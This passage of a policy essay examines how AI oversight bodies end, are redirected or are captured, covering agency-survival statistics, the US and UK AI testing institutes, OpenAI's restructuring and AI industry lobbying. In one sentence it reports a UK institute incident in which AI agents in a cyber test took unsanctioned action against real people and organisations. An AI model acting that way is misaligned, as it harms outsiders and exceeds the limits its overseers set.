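Elections explain much of why agencies end. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, because the agency's defenders then controlled neither. The risk was highest when one party had created the agency while controlling both and the other party now controlled both, which Lewis estimates more than tripled it. Wars more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganise the government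 to fight them.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by executive action. Statutory agencies account for about half of all the years observed in the cleaned data, so the overall rate of 3.8% a year splits into roughly 2.5% for them and 5% for the rest. At those rates, 28% of statutory agencies would survive fifty years, compared with 8% of the others. The statute may not explain the whole difference, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has broad support, which would protect the agency anyway.

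Age matters too. Carpenter and Lewis argue that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise, and then fall, whereas the standard view, from the economist Anthony Downs, was that an agency is most fragile at birth and grows safer every year. They reason that politicians know little about a new agency and learn about it from rare events such as a scandal or a disaster. Because closing an agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse, politicians wait until they have seen enough. The risk should therefore rise as the bad news comes in, then fall for the agencies that have avoided serious trouble.

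The data roughly fit. The hazard rate peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly, with another bump at 28 years, when few agencies are left to measure. Some of the decline may occur because weaker agencies end first, leaving those that were sturdier from the start. The early rise matters more for a new AI regulator. The first American and British AI safety institutes both date from November 2023, so they will reach the five-year mark in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

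### British ministers and international bodies

A British government with a majority in Parliament can close almost any agency it likes, so if changes of power cause agencies to close, British agencies should close in large numbers. Two studies differ on whether they do.

In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) followed executive agencies, which carry out government work such as issuing licences, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, to make their mark, especially when an agency gets a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better.

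Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied the survival of 723 bodies that were meant to work at arm's length from ministers, between 1985 and 2008. A change of governing party made no difference to whether these bodies survived. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies, which Greasley and Hanretty explain by arguing that governments set up independent regulators to reassure investors or the public, and lose that reassurance if they close them. Indebted governments closed more agencies, whereas Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were safer when the deficit was high, so the effect of tight budgets is unclear.

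The two British studies probably disagree largely because they deal with different kinds of body. An executive agency does a minister's work and the minister can rearrange it, whereas closing a regulator sends a signal to outsiders. The Food Standards Agency, which Britain set up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, shows how much this can matter. Press reports in 2010 suggested that the new government was thinking of abolishing it. The agency survived, but lost its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what it is sold as. Horse meat then turned up in ready meals labelled as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

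Britain's AI Security Institute has little of this protection. It sits inside a government department and has no statutory powers, so it is more like the agencies that ministers close to show they are making changes. It could gain some protection if companies and other governments came to rely on its tests, because a minister who closed it would then have to explain the decision to them.

International organisations end as well, though many stop working without being formally dissolved. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, counted the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer exist. In 2018 Julia Gray, who studies trade and regional co-operation, found that about half of international economic organisations were doing their jobs. A tenth were effectively dead, and nearly two-fifths were what Gray calls zombies,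 which carry on without making much progress towards their goals. A well-known zombie was the League of Nations, which was founded to prevent another world war. Its members did not formally dissolve it until April 1946, more than six years after the Second World War began.

### Policies that last a century

The best evidence on the other side comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who in 2023 traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff wanted to measure how much difference it makes whether a policy passes. Just counting how many old policies survive would have been misleading, because popular policies tend both to win votes and to last.

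The study compares proposals that narrowly passed a referendum with proposals that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually half the vote. Proposals that got 50.4% and 49.6% had about the same support, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed the results. If those that passed are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing must be the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

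Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force. So were just under 40% of the narrow losers, because their supporters had got them through at a later attempt, mostly in the first few decades. The loss of about a fifth of the winners over a century is equivalent to about 0.2% a year, less than a tenth of the rate for Lewis's agencies.

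Freitas-Groff found that important policies lasted just as well as minor ones, whether importance was measured by a subjective rating or by official forecasts of a policy's effect on state budgets. This suggests that the laws didn't survive merely because they were too minor for anyone to bother repealing. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. Other research that Freitas-Groff mentions found that presidents repeal executive orders less often than one might expect, which makes the quick repeal of Biden's AI order look less typical.

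In one partial exception, taxes and federal bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, probably because there is more room to bargain over them. Similarly, California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later.

Policies seem to last so long because people stop thinking about them. A referendum takes place when interest in a question is unusually high. Afterwards interest returns to normal, and hardly anyone has the energy to reopen the question, even if a majority would now vote the other way. Freitas-Groff found little sign that voters grew to like the policies, or that the policies built up their own supporters.

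AI rules may not last as long as the average policy put to a state referendum. Policies that had more news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. The difference was modest, but AI rules are likely to be among the less persistent, because AI affects a great many people, companies spend heavily on lobbying about it, and new models keep putting it back in the news.

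Biden's order fits the pattern. The duty to report on powerful models was the part people argued about, and it ended on the next president's first day. The requirements for agencies to appoint AI officers and list their software, which few voters have heard of, survived in revised form. A single case can't prove much, and the reporting duty also cost companies more, which may help explain why it ended. Still, anyone drafting an AI rule to last might do well to write one that attracts little public attention.

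### Why agencies die and policies live

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from treating an agency and a policy as the same thing. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Lewis rightly counts the commission as terminated, but the government went on regulating railways. Lewis says that the functions of terminated agencies mostly go somewhere else. The chance that the government gives up an agency's task is therefore much lower than the 3.8% chance that the agency ends.

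Some of those endings were repairs. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after hundreds of the savings banks it supervised had failed, and gave part of its job to a new Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished that office too after the next financial crisis. In *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on designing AI institutions, Stix (2021) assumes that new institutions are difficult to change once they exist. This is compatible with Lewis's finding. Stix also argues that building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, and if legislators agree, they will replace agencies that are hard to change instead of reforming them.

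Replacing an agency does some damage even when the new body inherits all its powers. Greasley and Hanretty point out that an agency's reputation for independence does not pass to its successor, which has to build its own. For AI, this loss could be serious. If Britain's institute were replaced, the companies that now volunteer their unreleased models to it would have to decide again whether to trust a new set of officials.

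Counting laws makes oversight look healthier than it is. A survey of legislation would count the Office of Technology Assessment as a success because its statute has stood for more than fifty years, but the office has had no staff since 1995. The 2025 chip-export rule would have counted as law even while officials had orders to ignore it. Carpenter and Lewis considered counting agencies that had stopped functioning but still existed in law. They decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and partly because formal closure often follows. Gray's work on "zombie" organizations suggests that such cases are common among international bodies.

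Oversight of AI needs both a law in force and an agency to enforce it, and the agency is more likely to fail. Suppose an AI statute has the same 0.2% chance of ending each year as the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, and the agency enforcing it has the 2.5% chance of a typical statutory agency. The law would have about a 90% chance of lasting fifty years and the agency a 28% chance. If Congress closed the agency, oversight would depend largely on whether Congress gave the work to another agency, as it did with the railways, or to nobody, as it did with technology assessment.

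## Mandate change: when the body survives but its purpose is rewritten

Lewis's figures show how often American agencies end, but they include as survivors agencies that keep their name or offices and take on a different purpose. Changes of purpose are harder to count than closures, because a researcher can look up a closure in a government manual but has to judge whether an agency's purpose has changed.

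Giving an organization a new purpose isn't always harmful. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity that became the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. After the vaccine succeeded, the charity turned to preventing birth defects instead of closing and wasting its national network of volunteers.

### Four kinds of institutional change

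The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen set out the usual classification in their 2010 essay *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right |
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside the old ones | The US Congress let private insurers offer plans within Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and kept the original scheme |
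| Drift | The rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect | The US minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while prices rose by about half |
| Conversion | People put an existing rule or body to a new use | The March of Dimes turned from polio to birth defects |

Conversion, or mandate change, can also put a law to uses its drafters did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to restrain business monopolies, and within four years federal judges were using it to stop strikes.

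Mahoney and Thelen also explain that the kind of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block a formal change, and on how much freedom the people applying the rules have to reinterpret them. Conversion is most likely when the defenders are weak and the rules leave plenty of room for interpretation. The AI testing bodies in Washington and London fit this description. Neither has a statute setting out its purpose, so the politician in charge can change it with a press release.

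A conversion is hard to see because most of what people would check stays the same. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the American testing centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The budget alone would not have shown that an institute for AI safety under President Biden had become a centre for AI innovation under President Trump. The staff and the office can stay too, and often there is no vote for a journalist to report.

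### The American testing centre

The American centre has changed its name twice, but its names are a poor guide to what happened to it.

The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the federal standards institute, NIST. It could not demand a model from a company or block a release, and relied on agreements with developers. NIST lists a pre-release test that the institute ran with its British counterpart. The institute also had a consortium of about 200 industry partners, whose original purpose, according to The National (2026), was to support "safe and trustworthy AI".

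In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The administration then chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had been voluntary.

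The centre kept much of its old work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

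Other tasks were harder to reconcile with that mission. The centre became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. It also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The people who tested American models for dangers therefore also had to oppose some of the rules other countries might write about those dangers.

The emphasis had moved further by March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented the centre's five focus areas. Three were about spreading American AI or tracking competition with China, and the other two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The consortium then took a new name and a focus on "innovation and adoption". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the 2025 renaming "more than cosmetic", and the focus areas support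 that. But the centre remained active, and received seventeen tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

#### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then removed him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes only one reason from the department, its decision to "move in a different direction". According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of its models.

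If the Post is right, the episode affected more than one job. A small testing centre needs people who know how the leading companies build their models, and most people with that knowledge have worked at one of those companies. Excluding those who worked for a company the White House dislikes further reduces the small number of qualified candidates.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), but in April the department had announced Fall simply as "the next Director". Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still acting director.

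#### What the public can read

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order that created the voluntary framework for sharing models. The order also set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. According to DLA Piper (2026), three departments carry out this process through bodies such as the National Security Agency. The agency's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

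About a week later, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work the centre was already doing.

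Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. But Tech Policy Press argues that outsiders find it difficult to contest decisions made inside an intelligence agency. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also objected, arguing in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

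The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, found that the Chinese model's safeguards let it help develop software attacks. A joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached a similar result. The centre's chemistry work also continued. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre in a partnership that began in February 2025, before the first change of name. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By early December the centre was also asking for comments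 on draft guidance about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) listed censorship among the risks of using a Chinese company's models, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 leave it out. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna asked why censorship was left out and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

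The larger gap is in public information about American models. All the single-model assessments that NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models, so the public can now learn more from NIST about those than about the American models that most Americans use. The gap began before the June instruction, since the pre-release test on NIST's list dates from when the centre still had "safety" in its name.

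#### A new name and a new boss

The second renaming left the centre's written tasks almost unchanged. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the likely reason, a presidential order directing the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

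The change in who directs the staff got no such announcement. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre. If this is correct, Cairncross was already involved in running the centre when he helped to stop its reports in June.

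In the Associated Press report, which ABC News carried in November, two unnamed former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officially, the centre still answers to the director of NIST. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to rule out, because no document sets out what the White House may ask for.

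The opposing view is that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. It needs both, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". A White House official told The Information that the centre was moved because of problems co-ordinating with the Commerce Department, which is plausible for a small unit two levels down in a large department.

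Congress may provide more money. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The committee approved the bill months before the reports that the White House would run the centre, so the prospect of more money doesn't depend on that arrangement.

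### Britain drops "safety" too

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the first American renaming. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on the criminal misuse of AI, which it runs with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

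The institute had no legal powers to lose, but its subject matter changed. Its 2023 founding plan had included AI's effects on society, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to dropping bias as a subject. Discriminatory software can do serious harm without threatening national security. But Britain's data-protection and equality regulators kept their powers over such software, so the country still had ways to correct it.

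The new name also exaggerates the change. The institute's researchers kept studying AI's effects on society. They took part in an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions, published in *Science* in December 2025. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the safety problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

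The UK AI Security Institute still publishes widely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes its first public analysis of how far openly available models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The institute has also published an incident report on itself, after AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It would have had good reason to withhold that report if its minister had wanted it to keep quiet.

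### OpenAI's nonprofit

A private overseer can also have its purpose rewritten, as happened at OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a company to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the company and capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

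The nonprofit board's control over OpenAI was weaker than it looked. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can sue to protect a charity's assets. The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%.

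The Foundation kept its formal powers over safety. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding on safety and security. The attorneys general got these terms in writing, whereas much of the old arrangement had rested on the board's general authority.

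The Foundation is less independent than the terms suggest. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, though OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two would not. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

Mahoney and Thelen's theory fits the outcome well. The attorneys general could block OpenAI from fully replacing its old structure, so it kept nonprofit control and added an ordinary company with shareholders underneath. This is closer to layering than to conversion, though the new company may gradually change what the nonprofit does.

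### Telling redirection from loss

A government that wins an election is entitled to change what its agencies work on. The Republican platform had promised a different approach to AI, and voters would have had reason to complain if officials had kept Biden's approach. So a test for loss of oversight can't simply compare a body's present purpose with its original one.

A better test asks two things:

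1. Did people who answer to voters make the change openly enough for legislators, courts and the public to challenge it?
2. If a later government wanted the old purpose back, could it resume the work with the staff, access and records that remain?

Openness matters because voters cannot reject a change they don't know about. Asking whether the body could resume its earlier work helps distinguish a change of priorities from a loss of ability. A new minister can quickly reverse a priority, but may need years to rebuild a team or regain companies' trust. A change that wasn't made openly deserves suspicion. If the body can no longer resume its earlier work, some oversight has been lost, even if the change was lawful and popular.

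Britain's renaming meets both criteria. A minister announced it publicly and said what the institute would stop doing. A later government that wanted more work on bias would need to hire some specialists, but it would inherit a working institute with access to the companies' models.

The American changes of 2025 also pass, though less easily. Lutnick published the new list of tasks, and the centre kept its agreements and its testing. The centre's duty to oppose foreign regulation may be unwise, but a new secretary could remove it.

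The changes of 2026 fail on openness. The public learned from unnamed sources about the instruction to stop reporting and the new lines of authority, and members of Congress had to write letters to ask what was happening. It is less clear how well a later government could resume the work. The centre still tests models before release, and a later government would presumably inherit the results. It would also inherit a centre that has struggled to keep a director, and companies would have to decide whether to trust that centre with their secrets. For now, officials can still learn about American AI models, but outsiders are less able to check what those officials learn or do about it, so Congress might never know if the White House softened a finding.

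The test has to be loosened to fit OpenAI because no government directed the change. Elected officials did negotiate it, and the main terms are public, so it does reasonably well on openness. Resuming the old purpose would be much harder. Investors now own shares with no cap on their returns, and a future board could not restore the cap without their agreement or a very large payment, so that part of the nonprofit's purpose is probably lost permanently. The power to halt a release remains, but the board also had strong formal powers in 2023, and its decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed within a week.

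## Capture: when the regulated industry steers the regulator

Officials can stop doing an agency's job without anyone changing its purpose, its budget or the law it applies. In 2006 and 2007 Southwest Airlines flew 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections, and managers at the Federal Aviation Administration allowed it. An inspector said he had found cracks and tried to ground the planes, but that supervisors who were friendly with the airline had stopped him.

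If he was right, this was capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), stress that an outcome counts as capture only if it is bad for the public and industry influence caused it. It isn't capture when a company warns a regulator that a proposed test won't work and the regulator adopts a better one, because the lobbying benefits the public. It also isn't capture when officials misjudge the technology and put a reporting threshold in the wrong place, because although the public loses, no company caused the mistake.

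Political redirection is harder to distinguish from capture. A government that promised voters lighter regulation and then delivers it isn't captive to the industry just because the industry is pleased. If the White House did tone down CAISSI's findings, that would be capture only if it acted because of the companies' influence rather than the president's own views.

### Why three companies can beat a hundred million people

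The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures. In his view, industries seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as ban competitors. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities and hadn't let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

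Stigler's theory needs a reason why voters put up with this, since they outnumber airlines. Mancur Olson, another economist, had supplied one in 1965. Suppose an AI safety rule would be worth $10 each to 100 million people and cost three companies $300 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $900 million, so the rule is worth having.

Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points. The campaign would be worth $30 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it even if the other two gave nothing. A citizen whose letter raised the rule's chances by one in a million would gain, on average, a thousandth of a cent. Citizens would also get the $10 without writing if enough other people wrote, so almost nobody except the companies campaigns.

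The public wins more often than the theory predicts. Taken literally, the theory implies that the public will nearly always lose. Yet Congress began regulating car safety in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader made dangerous cars a national scandal. In 1978 it opened airlines to competition, although most of the big airlines objected, and it later closed the board. Widely shared interests can win when someone makes a career of fighting for them, or when an issue becomes prominent enough to affect how people vote.

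AI may be becoming that prominent. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign-finance law, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Olson's three companies also agree with one another, while AI companies are spending money on opposite sides of the regulation debate.

### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

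Stigler worried about companies that want strict rules to keep rivals out. An industry can also capture its regulator to get weak rules, or none. Most of the AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this second kind of capture. They cited attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power that makes a model count as advanced.

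Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI rules against competitors. One expert thought companies had no reason to do this yet, because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That argument is much weaker now. Campaign Legal Center puts the American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and says it has already passed $100 billion this year by some measures. Another expert argued that a company able to pay for a billion-dollar training run will hardly notice the cost of a licence, which still seems right for the most powerful models.

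A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would add no expense for them, but their competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

Weak rules endanger oversight more than needlessly strict ones do, because officials who run a strict licensing system can still inspect a company and stop it, even if they also protect it from competition. But if the system drives out small companies, the few large ones left will, by Olson's logic, find it easier to act together when they later want something from the regulator.

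### How influence reaches officials

Companies often influence regulation before anyone drafts a rule, by shaping which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider normal. Researchers call this agenda-setting. For example, AI companies tell American policymakers that regulation would let China win an arms race, or urge them to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. A company can also publish its own safety policy early to give legislators a template. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this can be useful, because some voluntary policies are good.

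The former staffer also described how companies steer a debate into technical detail. A legislator who accepts those terms is like a civilian arguing strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can produce more.

Once officials start work on a rule, they need facts that the companies hold. A company can share flattering examples and withhold the rest. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when companies normally released such information. A company can also send officials more material than they can read, though this tactic came up in only one interview.

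Lobbyists make the industry's case in person, at private meetings, panels and dinners. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

Companies can also give officials a personal reason to be helpful. They can donate to a politician's campaign or to an opponent's, and they can hire officials, a practice known as the revolving door. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of technology companies. He then joined the French AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. The prospect of such a job can influence even officials who never take one, since anyone who might want to work at an AI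 company has a reason to avoid antagonizing the industry.

Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without any such reward. They meet its executives socially, admire what they have built, and defer to them as the people who understand the technology. One interviewee described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". This kind of influence is probably the hardest to detect, because nobody has to do anything improper or even notice it happening.

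Companies also influence the people officials listen to. Academics who study large models need computing power that universities can't afford and companies can lend. A company can also find a professor who already agrees with it and pay for a research centre. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind. A large share said they had. Journalists depend on companies for news, and private auditors and standards bodies are open to the same pressures.

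Most regulated industries use some of these channels, but officials who oversee AI depend on the industry for evidence and for scarce experts. A government chemist can buy a packet of cigarettes and test the smoke, but nobody outside OpenAI can test an unreleased OpenAI model unless the company allows it. The companies also have a lot at stake. According to Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a rule that cut either one's value by 1% would cost its owners nearly $10 billion.

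### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in nine.

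Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, but they worried about how much influence it had. The counts show how many experts considered each channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewer had also shown each expert a list of channels before asking. Only four experts considered donations important, but the interviews predate most of the industry's election spending.

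In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, for a total of 249 instances. The most common arguments against regulation in the articles were that it stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape.

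The total depends heavily on which articles the team read. The team took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The two readers also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so the final figures depend on how they settled their differences in discussion.

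The list is also broader than the usual meaning of capture. One of the mechanisms the readers found most often was disregard for existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A company that breaks copyright law may harm authors without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues worry that repeated violations will become the accepted way of doing business. The concern is reasonable, but it is about weak enforcement, which also has causes other than capture, such as a shortage of staff.

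Birhane and colleagues say they didn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their evidence shows that journalists report many kinds of corporate influence, which isn't enough to support that conclusion.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-funded companies can dominate notice and comment, the public consultation on new American regulations, by submitting more technical information than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this route to influence in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), which examined the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed near-copies from mass campaigns and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664.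 They used a language model to identify every source the comments cited, and checked its output against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand.

In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

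Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public-health consultations. About half of business comments included at least one self-citation, but that share was no larger than for other groups. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

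These results count against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research through public comments. We can conclude little from them about capture as a whole, because citations are only one kind of information and companies can also persuade officials in meetings. Tran and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any of the evidence changed a decision, because many of the 40 proceedings haven't yet produced a rule.

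### What the companies spent in 2026

Money is the easiest channel of influence to measure because American lobbyists and political committees have to report their spending. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a watchdog group's review of those disclosures, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same months, the most of any big technology company. Meta also lobbies on social media and other issues, and the disclosures don't show how much of the money went to lobbying on AI.

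Most of the growth in lobbying spending has come from the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its budget to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its budget to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in the Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* on digi.no.

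Much larger sums went into the November elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't co-ordinate with candidates. The biggest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a mandatory government filing, shows that it took in $50.3 million by the end of 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. The committee reported no small donations, which is broadly consistent with Olson's argument.

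By the end of March it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders had supplied the extra $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Campaign Legal Center puts the total from AI companies and their leaders, on all sides, at over $180 million.

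These are large sums for one industry but a small part of American political fundraising. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports that political action committees of all kinds raised $4.6 billion in 2025, about ninety times as much as Leading the Future. The AI donors followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose Fairshake network spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections, a record for an industry group, according to The Nation.

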